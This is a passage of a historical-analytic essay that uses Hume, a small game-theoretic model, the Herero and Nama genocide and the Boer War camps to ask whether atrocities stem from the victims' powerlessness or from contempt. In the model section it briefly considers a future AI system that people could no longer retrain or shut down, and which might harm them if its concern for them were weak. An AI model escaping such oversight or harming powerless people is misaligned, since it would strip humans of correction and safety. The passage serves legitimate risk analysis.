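# Powerlessness or contempt as the cause of atrocities in unequal wars, and what the answer implies for AI

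## The question, and how cases can separate the two causes

Armies at war usually do less harm than they could. They take prisoners instead of killing them, spare civilians, and leave certain weapons unused. Armies that kept such limits against their equals often dropped them against colonized or much weaker peoples. One familiar explanation is that the victims could not retaliate, so the stronger side had no reason to hold back. The other is that the stronger side despised them, as a lower race or as savages to whom the rules did not apply. In the best-known cases the victims were both powerless and despised, so we cannot tell from those cases which condition mattered. Some wars separate the two conditions, at least partly. Which one mattered bears on how a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) that hated nobody might treat people who could not hurt it.

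The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), set the two explanations almost side by side. He imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, too weak in body and mind to resist us or to make us suffer for even the worst provocation. He thought the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would require nothing of us. They could own no property against us and would have to give up whatever we coveted, and our compassion would be the only check on what we did. He reasoned that the rules of justice exist because they are useful. People of roughly equal strength all gain from keeping them, but when one side loses nothing by taking what it wants, the rules have no use and so do not bind it.

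Hume wrote that this is plainly our situation with regard to animals. In America, he continued, the great superiority of Europeans over Indians "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" towards them, and Europeans threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". His account therefore includes both a real difference in power and something Europeans imagined, that they stood to Indians as humans stand to animals.

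Scholars disagree about how far Hume shared the belief. Qu (2025), in *Hume's Cultural Bigotry*, lists several who worry that the passage asserts the inferiority of Indians, and one, Valls, who thinks the phrase "tempted us to imagine" marks the belief as a mistake. Limongi (2025), in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, reads the comparison with animals as an opinion that Hume attributes to Europeans, himself included, and the superiority as something he asserts outright. That seems the best reading of the grammar. Hume was not a neutral witness in any case, since in a notorious footnote, which Qu reprints, he suspected Black people of being "naturally inferior to the whites". Salter, in *Hume and mutual advantage*, rejects the common view that Hume's theory would justify taking the land of defenceless peoples. But whether Hume excused the Europeans matters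 less here than his account of what motivated them.

The words "even of humanity" matter here because, by Hume's own theory, weakness in the victim dissolves only justice. The duty of gentle treatment survives. In *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, Sugden (2019) argues, mainly from Hume's earlier *Treatise*, that Hume thought such duties no less binding than those of justice, though they arise from different feelings. If so, powerlessness alone does not explain why Europeans abandoned humanity as well, and the false belief is the obvious candidate for the rest of the explanation. Alternatively, compassion may be weak in most people unless some fear of consequences backs it up. Hume did not pursue the question.

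### Terms

*Restraint* here means holding back from harm one could do to an enemy. *Reciprocity* is restraint that each side keeps up because it expects the other to answer good treatment with good and bad with bad. A *power asymmetry* is a difference in strength that leaves one side unable to seriously hurt the other in return for mistreatment. The weaker side may still be useful. For example, conquerors may keep a defenceless people alive for their labour but deny them freedom.

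Asymmetry comes in degrees. Limongi points out that none of Hume's real examples matches his imaginary species, since animals, Indians and women can all make their resentment felt to some extent. But some of the influence she has in mind works through sympathy, when the strong party sees suffering and feels some of it. That influence belongs under *concern*, the weight an agent gives to the victim's interests for their own sake, apart from any fear of retaliation.

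*Contempt* here means a racial or ideological belief that the victims are inferior or count for less. It may simply remove concern for them, as when a settler clears a valley and gives no more thought to its inhabitants than to the trees. Or it may come with hatred, which makes the victims' suffering a goal in itself. Psychologists make a related distinction between instrumental violence, which serves some further end, and moral violence, which the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves. An official who hates a population may accept losses to keep harming it, while one who feels nothing for it will stop when the harm is no longer useful.

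### Reciprocity in the present laws of war

Modern law rejects the idea that a victim's protection should depend on what the victim's side can do in return. Bryan Peeler's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Lieber Institute, West Point, 2025) traces how the law changed. The Lieber Code of 1863, an early codification of the laws of war, justified humane treatment of prisoners partly by the hope that the enemy would do the same. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require compliance "in all circumstances" and forbid reprisals (violations committed in response to violations) against prisoners and civilians.

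Governments still reason in the older way, in terms of reciprocity. When the Additional Protocols of 1977 extended protection in wars against irregular forces, the United States and Britain objected that such fighters would offer no guarantees in return. Russia and Ukraine have exchanged prisoners regularly during their present war. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) grants in its legal casebook that reciprocity and fear of reprisals may contribute to respect for the law.

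The mine ban is a recent example. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reported that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines in December 2025, and that Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. Ukraine had announced its own withdrawal the previous summer, and its president complained that Russia "has never been a party to this convention" (Washington Times, 2025). According to the Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty*, the departing states all cited a changed security environment, with a potential enemy that is stronger and has not accepted the same limits.

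Here the weaker states gave up a limit on how they would fight the stronger one, and contempt played no visible part. The evidence is modest, though, because leaving a weapons treaty is very different from killing prisoners, and because *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) gives a second reason for rethinking the treaty: the war in Ukraine has shown that mines are militarily useful.

Retaliation can also come from someone other than the victims. In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), Peeler distinguishes *specific* reciprocity, the direct exchange of restraint for restraint, from *diffuse* reciprocity, in which a state behaves well because it expects other states to reward a good reputation over time. He adds *strategic* reciprocity, in which restraint wins allies or strengthens later claims. After the attacks of September 2001, some Americans argued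 that terrorists who ignored the Geneva rules had no claim to their protection. Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, replied that keeping the rules preserved America's own claims on others. Peeler concludes that these wider forms of reciprocity can protect people in very unequal wars. But they work only if somebody outside the war cares what happens to the victims, and onlookers who share the perpetrators' contempt may not.

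Peeler also writes that the worst violations often occur when one side denies reciprocity altogether, for instance by dehumanizing its enemies. This may well be right, but it doesn't separate the two causes. Neither does the word "barbarians" in another passage of Hume's, where he held that a civilized nation fighting barbarians "who observed no rules even of war" must drop the rules too. His argument rests on the enemy's conduct, so it would apply to a strong enemy who broke the rules but not to a weak one who kept them. But calling people barbarians also judges them inferior, and an army that has made that judgement may not examine their conduct closely.

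### A small model

A little algebra shows how power and attitude combine. The model below is a deliberate simplification and comes from no published source. It describes an army that decides, period after period, whether to violate a limit. The quantities are:

- g, the gain per period from violating, such as captured food or guards freed for other work;
- h, the value the army places on the harm itself, which is zero without hatred;
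- m, its concern for the victims, counted as a cost of harming them;
- L, the cost per period of full retaliation;
- r, the share of L that the victims, or others acting for them, can inflict, from 0 to 1;
- d, the weight the army puts on the next period compared with this one.

Suppose that any violation brings retaliation in every later period. An army that starts violating then has no reason to stop so long as the violations themselves pay, because the retaliation will come anyway. It collects g + h − m in each period, beginning at once, and pays r·L in each period, beginning one period later. A payment of 1 in every period from now on is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − d). The same payments starting one period late are worth d/(1 − d). Violating is therefore worth

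(g + h − m)/(1 − d) − d·r·L/(1 − d).

Count restraint as zero. The army does at least as well by holding back when the expression above is zero or less, and multiplying through by 1 − d leaves the condition

g + h − m ≤ d·r·L.

The left side is the army's net gain from a violation, and the right side is what it has to fear from one. With d = 0.9, L = 10 and g = 3, the right side is 9r.

| Attitude to the victims | h | m | g + h − m | Smallest r that sustains restraint |
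|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some concern, no hatred | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| No concern, no hatred | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| No concern, and hatred | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.78 |

With these numbers, losing concern makes a moderate difference and hatred a large one. An enemy who can inflict half of full retaliation is safe from an indifferent army but not from one that hates him. At r = 0 the right side is zero, so the outcome depends only on whether m outweighs g + h. Concern would have to reach 3 if there were no hatred, and 7 if h were 4.

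Either weakness or contempt can be enough to break restraint. With r = 0.5, h = 0 and m = 1, restraint holds because 2 is less than 4.5. Cutting r to 0.1 breaks it with no change of attitude, and replacing the concern with hatred while r stays at 0.5 breaks it with no change of power. The two causes can also amplify each other. If r falls only to 0.3, restraint holds because 2 is still below 2.7. If the concern is removed but r stays at 0.5, restraint also holds, since 3 is below 4.5. Both changes together break it, since 3 is above 2.7. In a war like that, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the atrocity came from each cause, because both were needed.

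The case that matters for forecasts about AI is r = 0. A system far more capable than people might have no hatred of them and very little to fear from them. Its lack of contempt would be reassuring if contempt caused the atrocities of unequal wars. But if powerlessness was enough to cause them, people's safety would depend on whether the system's concern for them outweighed what it stood to gain from harming them. Developers can still retrain a system or switch it off, so r is not zero today. The worry is about systems on which those measures would no longer work.

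### What the model leaves out

In *Modeling Minutia* (2009), the political scientist James Morrow built a fuller set of models to go with his data on compliance across wars. In one, soldiers from two armies meet in pairs, and each decides whether to honour a rule or violate it. The soldiers differ in how much they dislike violating it. Each knows that his opponent may violate it first, and that being the only one to honour it can be the worst outcome.

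The same situation can therefore have quite different stable outcomes. If the temptation to violate is 0.2 and the harm to a soldier who honours the rule alone is −1.2, on a scale where mutual violation is worth −1, Morrow's formulas give three stable outcomes, in which about 28 per cent, about 72 per cent, or all of the soldiers violate the rule. The only difference in conditions among the three is what soldiers expect of the other side. Two wars could match in power and in attitude and still go differently, so any single pair of cases is weak evidence.

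There are other causes that could produce an atrocity in an unequal war with little help from either weakness or contempt.

*Military desperation.* Hume thought that the rules of justice lapse in a shipwreck or a starving city, when keeping them means death. An army close to defeat may reason the same way. In the small model, g rises because the violation might save the army, and d falls because the army doubts it will survive to suffer retaliation. This cause should affect the losing side more. Morrow's model of whole states at war also contains an opposite tendency, in which violations become more attractive as a side gets closer to victory because each further battle is then worth more to it.

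*Seizure of land.* When the aim is to settle a territory, the people living there are the obstacle, so removing them brings a large and permanent gain. Expelling or killing them also destroys their power to retaliate, so a people who could hit back fairly hard at the start may be unable to a year later. The small model is wrong to hold this power fixed.

Atrocities may also result from army routine, when soldiers do what their training and standing orders have made normal without deliberating. In Morrow's model, discipline depends on how easily the army can detect violations. If detection is easy enough, the government monitors its troops just enough to deter all violations. Otherwise it does not monitor them at all, and every soldier whose scruples are weaker than the temptation commits violations. An army with poor policing, or with a doctrine of annihilating the enemy, might mistreat anyone.

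*Fear of irregular fighters.* Where guerrillas live among civilians, soldiers may see every villager as a possible attacker, and commanders may see the whole population as the enemy's supply system. Weaker peoples often fight this way because they would lose an open battle. Irregular warfare and powerlessness therefore tend to occur together, and it is easy to mistake one cause for the other.

### Comparisons that could tell the causes apart

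The useful cases are those in which only one of the two conditions is present. Some victims were weak but not despised, while others were despised but could retaliate or had a government willing to do it for them. Four simple hypotheses make different predictions about these two groups.

| What it takes for restraint to fail | Weak but not despised | Despised but able to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
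| Powerlessness, whatever the attitude | Atrocity | Restraint |
| Contempt, whatever the power | Restraint | Atrocity |
| Either one | Atrocity | Atrocity |
| Both together | Restraint | Restraint |

Athens's treatment of the small Greek island of Melos is a candidate for the first column, and the Confederacy's treatment of captured Black Union soldiers for the second. Real cases will not fit the columns exactly, because both conditions are matters of degree. If an army mistreats a despised enemy who had some power to hit back, that does not show that retaliation is useless against contempt. In the worked example a hated enemy needed an r of 0.78, and perhaps this one had only 0.5. It is more informative if an army holds back from people it openly despises, and does so when they acquire a protector, because this shows that fear of retaliation can restrain contempt. And if an army massacres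 people it regards as its own kind, then racial contempt is not necessary for a massacre.

Another kind of comparison follows one perpetrator across different victims. Britain in South Africa, Germany with its Jewish prisoners of war, and Japan against China and the United States all roughly fit this description. The army's doctrine, discipline and leadership stay about the same, which removes several rival causes, but the victims usually differ in more than one way. A change over time, such as a threat of retaliation made in the middle of a war, provides a better test. Racial beliefs seldom change in a few weeks, so if conduct changes soon after the threat, power is a more likely cause than contempt.

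Two cautions apply to all such evidence. First, the relevant measure is the retaliation the perpetrators expected, which may differ greatly from what the victims could have inflicted, and contempt itself can lead an army to underestimate an enemy. Second, the historical record covers massacres much more fully than the occasions when a strong army could have attacked a weak people but left them alone. A collection of atrocities can therefore show that the victims were often powerless, but not that powerless people usually suffer atrocities.

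The hardest difficulty is that power may itself cause contempt. Hume wrote that the superiority of Europeans in America tempted them into the belief. If domination breeds contempt, then power does some of its harm through contempt, and a historian who compares only equally despised peoples will miss that part of the effect. Contempt may also come after the killing, as an excuse for it. Or it may help create the weakness, as when an army refuses to recognize its enemies as lawful soldiers and so excludes them from prisoner exchanges.

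Domination need not work this way. Hume thought that women could commonly win a share in the rights of society, even though men in many nations had reduced them to something like slavery. Limongi takes this to mean that living closely together can widen concern even where the inequality of force remains. Contempt recorded before a conquest is therefore better evidence of a separate cause than anything the conquerors wrote afterwards.

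## German South West Africa, 1904–1908: weakness and contempt together

In 1904 the Herero people of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rose against colonial rule, and the Nama soon followed. The German army drove much of the Herero nation into a desert to die, and thousands of Herero and Nama prisoners died in its camps. Most historians class this as genocide. The army despised its victims, who had little power to retaliate, so we cannot separate the two causes by looking at this war alone. But German conduct changed several times between 1904 and 1907, and historians who disagree about the causes have compared the war with other colonial campaigns. These changes and comparisons rule out some explanations.

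### From the rising to the camps

Germany claimed the territory in 1884. According to *Les guerres coloniales allemandes en Chine et en Afrique (1900–1908)* (Kuss, 2012), it was one and a half times the size of the German Empire and had about 200,000 inhabitants. It was the only German colony in Africa whose climate seemed fit for permanent German settlement. Settlers defrauded Africans, sometimes murdered or raped them, and took more and more Herero land. On 12 January 1904 the Herero attacked German farms and besieged the main settlements, and within days they held the centre of the colony except for the military posts.

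The Herero attackers killed 123 Germans. Their leaders had ordered them to spare women, children and missionaries, and Zimmerer (2024), in *From Windhoek to Auschwitz*, finds that they obeyed almost without exception. But false rumours spread that they had slaughtered and mutilated hundreds. German soldiers and settlers responded without the same restraint, and their massacres drove more Herero into the war.

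The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted the Herero disarmed, confined to reservations and "politically dead". But he warned against those who wanted to annihilate them. He argued that nobody could simply exterminate a people of sixty or seventy thousand, and that the colony needed them as herders and labourers. Berlin thought him too lenient and gave the command to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, a veteran of colonial wars in East Africa and China.

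Trotha planned to encircle the Herero at the Waterberg, a massif where they had gathered with their families and cattle, apparently expecting an offer of peace. There was no railway beyond Windhoek, and German forces took three months to reach the Waterberg, according to Kalb's *Environing Empire*. They attacked on 11 August. Most of the Herero broke out and fled east into the Omaheke, a largely waterless semi-desert. German troops drove them on, shot stragglers and occupied the water holes along the desert's edge, and thousands died of thirst. Major Ludwig von Estorff, who led one of the pursuing cavalry units, later described people fleeing from one failing well to the next.

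On 2 October Trotha proclaimed that his men would shoot every Herero found within German territory, armed or unarmed, and that he would take in no more women or children. In an order to his troops the same day, he said he expected them to take no more male prisoners. He told them to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run, though they could run only into the desert.

Berlin made him withdraw the proclamation on 8 December. By then the Nama had also gone to war, fighting in small bands that avoided open battle. The Germans now interned Herero, and later Nama, in concentration camps, an idea they took from the British in South Africa. Of about 17,000 prisoners, 7,682 (more than 45 per cent) died between October 1904 and March 1907.

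Nobody knows how many people died, because there was no reliable count of the population before the war. The estimates Kuss collects range from 35,000 to 100,000 Herero before the war and from 14,000 to 16,000 after it, which implies a loss of 19,000 to 86,000 people, or 54 to 86 per cent. The Nama fell from about 20,000 to between 9,000 and 13,000, a loss of 35 to 55 per cent. Some Herero escaped into British territory, so not all of the missing were dead. Zimmerer's chapter *No German Sonderweg in ‘Race Warfare’* gives figures of up to 80 per cent of the Herero and half of the Nama.

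### Did Trotha arrive with the plan?

Zimmerer holds that Trotha did, at least in outline. In his account, Trotha believed in a coming race war and knew before he landed that the campaign would end with the destruction of the Herero. The failed battle and the shortage of supplies only gave him the occasion. Zimmerer also sees colonial rule as one source of the ideas and practices that the Nazis later used in eastern Europe, though he denies that it led directly to them. Benjamin Madley, another historian, has argued for a similar connection. If they are right, the connection helps explain the 1940s but adds little to our understanding of why Trotha acted as he did in 1904.

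Zimmerer relies on three pieces of evidence for Trotha's intentions, and they are of unequal strength. One is an order Trotha gave in June 1904, while still on board ship, authorizing his officers to have armed rebels shot without trial. He had not yet met any difficulty in the field, so frustration cannot explain the order. But in it he described such shootings as already customary in this war, and he threatened severe punishment for soldiers who killed people on their own initiative. The order shows that he was ready to kill captured fighters, but not that he had decided to destroy a people.

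His argument with Leutwein, also before the battle, is more telling. Leutwein said that the colony needed Herero labour. Trotha answered that in a white settler colony the whites should do the work themselves, and so dismissed the main selfish reason for keeping the Herero alive.

In his most quoted statement, Trotha wrote that Africans yielded only to force and that he would annihilate the rebellious tribes "with rivers of blood". He wrote this in a letter to Leutwein dated 5 November 1904, almost three months after the battle of the Waterberg. He may have been stating a belief he had held for years, but the letter alone cannot prove what he intended in July.

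Isabel Hull's *Absolute Destruction* (2005) gives the main rival account, in which racial ideology is secondary. As the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online summarizes it, the German army had learned from its victory over France in 1870–71 to seek total military solutions. When the decisive battle failed, Trotha followed standard procedure and pursued the enemy. When the enemy would not stand and fight, he sealed off the desert. Other European armies had similar habits, but no civilian authority in Germany could stop the escalation.

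The order of events and the officers' training both fit Hull's argument well. Kuss writes that German officers learned above all how to win a battle of annihilation between two armies and learned almost nothing about colonial war. Hull's claim that the army lacked civilian restraint is weaker, because some civilians in the colony did not want to restrain it. Kuss finds that the civil administration supported the neglect of prisoners. In July 1905 the deputy governor, Hans Tecklenburg, wrote that the Herero's physical suffering would keep them from rebelling again for generations, though he regretted the economic loss.

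Trotha's letter to the General Staff of 4 October 1904 can support either historian. He asked a military question, how to end the war, and answered that "the nation as such must be destroyed" or, if tactics could not achieve that, expelled. He was treating a whole people as the enemy, not only its fighters. His proclamation two days earlier had instead used the language of moral violence. He wrote that the Herero had murdered, robbed and mutilated wounded soldiers and were now too cowardly to go on fighting.

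It seems likely that Trotha was already willing to commit atrocities when he arrived, and that the failure at the Waterberg determined when and how he committed them. Zimmerer objects that Hull leaves out the ideology, and Trotha's exchange with Leutwein supports that objection. But there is no sign that Trotha planned to use the desert against the Herero before they fled into it.

### The humiliation of a strong army

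Matthias Häussler's *The Herero Genocide* (English edition, 2021) puts emotion at the centre and traces the genocidal stance to the colonial state's weakness and military failures. Zeller notes in a review, *Matthias Häussler’s ‘The Genocide of the Herero’*, that Häussler could use Trotha's handwritten war diary, which only three historians had been able to see.

A colonial state can be weak even when its victims are powerless, because an army can be strong enough to destroy people without being able to control them. In 1889 the German force in this huge territory had 21 white soldiers, and even in 1904 the Herero won several engagements before reinforcements arrived. Kuss adds evidence of wounded pride. The Emperor and the high command feared that the world would see them as no match for "savages", and British and French military newspapers were already mocking them. A French paper wrote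 in June 1904 that the Germans had sent troops in small groups and let the revolt grow.

Humiliation of this kind depends on contempt, because failing to beat an enemy one regards as an equal is much less shameful. It also requires the enemy to have some real strength, or there would have been no failure. Häussler's explanation therefore describes one way the two conditions can work together. The Herero were strong enough to embarrass the German army but too weak to deter it.

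### Objections within Germany

Several Germans objected at the time, for different reasons. Estorff proposed to Trotha that he show mercy and take the survivors back. He thought the policy was both cruel and foolish, and believed the Herero had already been punished enough. Leutwein's arguments were mostly economic. He later complained that Germany had spent several hundred million marks to wipe out the colony's cattle and two thirds of its African workforce. The Social Democrats criticized the army's methods in parliament and in their newspapers but rarely organized public protests.

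None of this had much influence in Berlin. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff, told the chancellor in November 1904 that one could agree with Trotha's wish to annihilate the nation or drive it out, but that Trotha lacked the power to do it. Small groups of Herero kept slipping back through the German lines, typhus and malaria were spreading among the troops, and men were needed for the Nama war. Zimmerer also mentions a fear that other countries would use the proclamation as propaganda, which is a weak case of Peeler's diffuse reciprocity. But foreign opinion also worked in the other direction, because mockery in the foreign military press had made the Germans more anxious for a complete victory.

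After it had won, the army kept strong forces in the desert when it needed them in the south, and it killed people whose labour the colony wanted. Indifference alone is a poor explanation for acts that harmed Germany's own interests. Hatred would explain them, but so would an officer's belief that only total victory counts.

### One army in three wars

Kuss compares South West Africa with two other German wars to test whether racism or military training was enough to produce genocide. If either was, genocide should have happened wherever the army fought colonized or despised people. In China in 1900–1901, German troops joined seven other powers in suppressing the Boxers, a movement against missionaries and foreigners. In German East Africa, now mainland Tanzania, they put down the Maji Maji rising of 1905–1908, whose fighters believed a medicine of water, maize and millet would protect them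 from bullets. The German soldiers in these wars came from the same society, with its nationalism and racism, and most had similar training, yet the violence took different forms.

| | China | South West Africa | East Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| German aim | Punishment, and defence of economic interests | Lasting rule and a white settler colony | Lasting rule, without a purely white settler colony |
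| Size of force | About 22,600 Germans in an allied army of 90,000 | Up to 14,000 | At most 3,700, largely African soldiers |
| Situation of the troops | Enough men and medical care | Short of food, water and transport | Few in number, but able to find food |
| Main violence | Looting, rape, massacres, burning of villages | Driving people into the desert, deadly camps | Shootings, burning of villages and crops, famine |
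| Estimated deaths | No reliable total | Roughly 19,000 to 86,000 Herero missing, and 7,000 to 11,000 Nama | 75,000 to 300,000 |

The Chinese case shows the risk of inferring too much from what leaders said. Emperor Wilhelm II told the departing troops to give no quarter and take no prisoners, words as bloodthirsty as anything Trotha wrote. Most of the Germans arrived too late for the fighting and went on punitive expeditions instead. Between December 1900 and May 1901, 35 of these expeditions were purely German. The violence was terrible but sporadic, and other nations' troops took part in it. The American commander, Adna Chaffee, estimated that for every real Boxer killed since the capture of Peking, the allies had killed fifty harmless labourers, some of them women and children.

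In East Africa the troops burned villages and food stores on purpose. One captain, Curt von Wangenheim, wrote that only hunger and misery could bring about final submission. In 1907 the German parliament was told that 75,000 Africans had died. The Tanzanian historian Gilbert Gwassa later calculated 250,000 to 300,000 deaths, about a third of the population in the war zone. Fifteen whites, 389 African soldiers and auxiliaries, and 66 porters died on the German side. Kuss does not call this genocide, because the army did not single out particular peoples and the civil administration did not continue the destruction after the war.

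She attributes the difference to the "theatre of war", her term for all the conditions in a given place. In South West Africa these included the plan for a white colony, ridicule from abroad and a supply crisis in which soldiers saw prisoners as rivals for food. Lehmann (2018), reviewing her book *German Colonial Wars and the Context of Military Violence*, concludes from the comparison that one can't generalize about German conduct from any one of these wars.

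That conclusion is sound but limited. Racism and German training cannot have been enough to cause genocide, since both were also present in East Africa. The Chinese case is weaker evidence because German racial theorists ranked the Chinese above Black Africans, so the level of contempt was not quite the same. Kuss also has only three wars to compare, and they differed in many ways, so she cannot show which local condition made the difference.

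More importantly, restraint failed in all three wars she compares. In each, the Germans despised their opponents, had little to fear from them afterwards, and killed civilians on a large scale. East Africa may well have had the most dead. Local conditions seem to have decided what form the atrocities took and whether they became an attempt to destroy a people, but they do not explain why the Germans felt free to commit atrocities at all.

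### Methods shared among empires

In the *Introduction* to a study of British, German and Dutch colonial warfare between about 1890 and 1914, Menger (2025) argues that the Germans were not unusual in this. He finds the same five rules of thumb in all three empires: make a "moral effect" on the native mind, take the offensive boldly, let the enemy feel force before anything else, punish, and kill a great many. Officers learned these rules less from books than from each other as they moved between colonies. He also describes manuals, in Einsichten's *A conversation with Tom Menger about colonial warfare* (2023), that advised checking the wind when burning a hut and setting fire to the roof first.

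Menger's explanation gives contempt a larger role than Kuss's does. He accepts that some of these rules may have begun as practical responses. Colonial armies faced guerrillas and were too small to hold territory, so they used terror in place of a permanent presence. But by the 1890s, he argues, officers had come to think of the rules as knowledge about how to fight other races, and they applied them from the first day of a war, before frustration had built up. Trotha's shipboard order looks like an example. If Menger is right, an imbalance of power helped to create the racial doctrine, and the doctrine then caused further harm itself.

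Menger's comparison rules out the idea that extreme colonial violence needed a peculiarly German cause, whether in the army or in the national character. He presents this as a criticism of Zimmerer, but Zimmerer's chapter also rejects the idea that Germany followed a special path in race war. The comparison counts more against Hull, although she could reply that she was explaining why one campaign escalated to genocide. The American war in the Philippines gives her some support, because the civil administration there stepped in to stop the army's worst excesses, according to research that Zimmerer cites. Even so, 1914-1918-online gives estimates of 250,000 to 750,000 civilian casualties in that war.

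Menger cannot separate contempt from weakness, however, because he compares colonial wars with wars among Europeans, and colonized peoples were both weaker than European opponents and held in more contempt. European armies fought each other under the Geneva and Hague conventions but did not apply those rules to peoples they called savages. Menger attributes the exclusion to racism, but colonized peoples could seldom punish a European army for breaking the rules, and that might have been reason enough to exclude them.

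### The Nama before and after they surrendered

One sequence of events in the war comes closer to isolating the effect of power. The Nama knew the country better than the Germans and were more mobile, and they tied down large German forces for years. In April 1905 Trotha threatened them with the fate of the Herero, but he promised to spare those who surrendered, except anyone who had murdered whites or ordered such murders. After his recall in November 1905, the army opened negotiations. One large group, led by Samuel Isaak, gave up its weapons on the understanding that its members would settle in the district of Gibeon.

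The Germans broke the agreement. In September 1906 they shipped 1,700 of these Nama, including women and children, to a camp on Shark Island, off the harbour of Lüderitzbucht. The missionary Emil Laaf recorded scurvy, dried pulses that the prisoners had no means to cook, and as many as 27 deaths in a day. Almost 500 men had begun blasting rock for a quay, but so many fell sick or died that the work had to stop. According to Laaf, the regional commander, Berthold von Deimling, said that no Nama would leave the island alive while he was in charge.

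There is no reason to think the Germans despised the Nama more in 1906 than in 1905, but by 1906 the Nama no longer had weapons. This suggests that their power to fight had won them promises, if not decent treatment, and that those promises lost their value once they could no longer fight. The evidence is limited, though. German troops had occupied water holes during the war to kill Nama by thirst, so the ability to fight back had never protected them well. Deimling's remark also sounds like hatred, which he might have shown earlier if he had had the opportunity.

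In April 1907, Estorff took command of the colony's troops. He had personally promised some of the prisoners better treatment and felt that the camp dishonoured him as an officer. He moved it to the mainland, and the death rate fell sharply. The prisoners were as helpless under him as they had been under Deimling, so helplessness alone did not determine their fate. But because nobody on the island could do anything to either commander, the prisoners' fate depended heavily on Deimling's malice and Estorff's sense of honour.

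We cannot tell from this war whether helplessness would have been as dangerous without racial contempt, because the Germans in South West Africa never held an equally defenceless population that they regarded as their own kind.

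## The South African War, 1899–1902: camps for white families and for black families

The Boers were white Protestant farmers, mostly of Dutch descent, who governed two small republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. During the South African War, the British army burned their farms and interned their families in camps, where about 28,000 people died. It interned black Africans from the same districts in separate camps. The same army therefore held two defenceless populations at the same time, but by the racial ideas of the day only the black Africans were inferior.

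### From open war to the camps

Britain signed the Hague Convention on land warfare in July 1899, shortly before the war began. The two sides fought a conventional war at first, and the British took Pretoria, the Transvaal's capital, in June 1900. Richardson (2025), in *Counterinsurgency*, explains that the Boers turned to guerrilla fighting in the second half of that year because they could no longer hold ground but would not give up their independence. According to Wessels in *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, the entire Afrikaner population of the two republics was only about 219,000.

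The commandos, as the Boers called their mounted units, could still ambush columns and cut railways, but they could no longer defend their families or retaliate in kind against British ones. They held no British towns, and they moved too often to keep prisoners. In *The Brunt of the War and Where It Fell*, the British philanthropist Emily Hobhouse lists Boer threats of reprisal among the events of early 1901, next to Kitchener's decision to sweep the whole country, which he carried out despite them.

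Lord Roberts, the British commander, began the farm burning, and his successor, Lord Kitchener, expanded it into a scorched-earth policy. The farms gave the commandos food, shelter and information. The burning left women and children homeless, and the army moved them into camps. Van Heyningen (2010), in *A tool for modernisation*, finds little planning. The Colonial Office at first saw the camps as poor relief, while Kitchener saw clearing the land as military strategy.

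### How the deaths came about

The camps crowded thousands of country people, many of them small children, into tents beside towns that could not supply them. Middelburg had 563 white inhabitants in 1890, and its camp at one point held more than 7,000 people. Supplies came by a single railway line, which guerrillas kept cutting, and the army's needs took priority. In Bloemfontein, typhoid had contaminated every water source, and each inmate received about a pint of boiled water a day.

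Measles caused the most deaths. Many children had no immunity because the disease was not constantly present in rural South Africa. It spread through the camps between about February and November 1901. Van Heyningen cites an analysis of the Transvaal camps in which measles accounted for 42 to 43 per cent of deaths, and measles and pneumonia together for 61 per cent.

Poor food made the diseases deadlier. In February 1901 an adult's weekly ration in the Transvaal was seven pounds of meal or flour and two pounds of meat, with some salt, coffee and sugar. Children under twelve got half. J. S. Haldane, a doctor who opposed the war, analysed the diets and told the Colonial Office that inadequate food was probably the main reason so many people were dying. The Colonial Office's own consultant largely agreed.

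In October 1901, inmates at Brandfort were dying at a yearly rate of 1,166 per 1,000, fast enough to kill everyone in the camp within a year if nobody new had arrived. Management made a large difference. Bethulie, with an inept superintendent and often drunk doctors, lost 1,370 people from an average population of about 3,000. Norvals Pont also had measles, but under a strict and capable superintendent its death rate stayed well below the average for all the camps. So the British could have interned these families with far fewer deaths, even in the middle of a war and with the medicine of 1901.

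The figures for the black camps are much less certain. Van Heyningen gives 14,154 known deaths and thinks the real number may have been at least 20,000. South African History Online puts the population of the black camps at 89,407 at the end of December 1901, and Benneyworth's *Traces of forced labour* (2016) puts the number interned during the war at more than 110,000. The table compares these with the figures for the white camps, using the population returns reprinted in Stanley's *Black Labour and the Concentration System of the South African War* and the share of children given in World History Encyclopedia's *British Concentration Camps in the Boer War*.

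| | White camps | Black camps |
|---|---|---|
| People held | More than 90,000 in July and August 1901 | 89,407 in December 1901 |
| Deaths | About 28,000, some 80 per cent of them children | 14,154 known, perhaps 20,000 or more |
| Worst month | October 1901 | December 1901, with 2,831 deaths |

The December deaths in the black camps amount to a yearly rate of about 380 per 1,000. This figure is rough because most of the black camp records were destroyed and those that survive can be misleading. Stanley points out that from the middle of 1901 the British moved many black internees to deserted Boer farms but kept filing returns under the old camp names, so some historians have counted scattered farm settlements as camps. Personal accounts don't fill the gap either. According to Mpho Manaka's talk on The Heritage Portal, black internees left only a handful of testimonies, which researchers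 collected in the 1970s, while Boer women left a great many recollections.

### Desperation in an army that was winning

The political scientist Alexander Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* that governments attack civilians mainly when they are desperate to win a long war and save their own soldiers' lives, or when they want to annex land and remove the people on it. In his case study of this war, he attributes the British policy to desperation. He reports that statistics on wars since 1816 support the general pattern.

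Britain was "desperate" only in the sense that it was losing time and men in a guerrilla war it had expected to be over. It was in no danger of defeat. In *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007), Downes uses the same war to study how indiscriminate violence can succeed against guerrillas, so in his view the army had something to gain. His other motive, annexation, fits less well. Britain did annex both republics, but it meant to govern the Boers rather than replace them, unlike Trotha, who wanted a colony in which whites did all the work.

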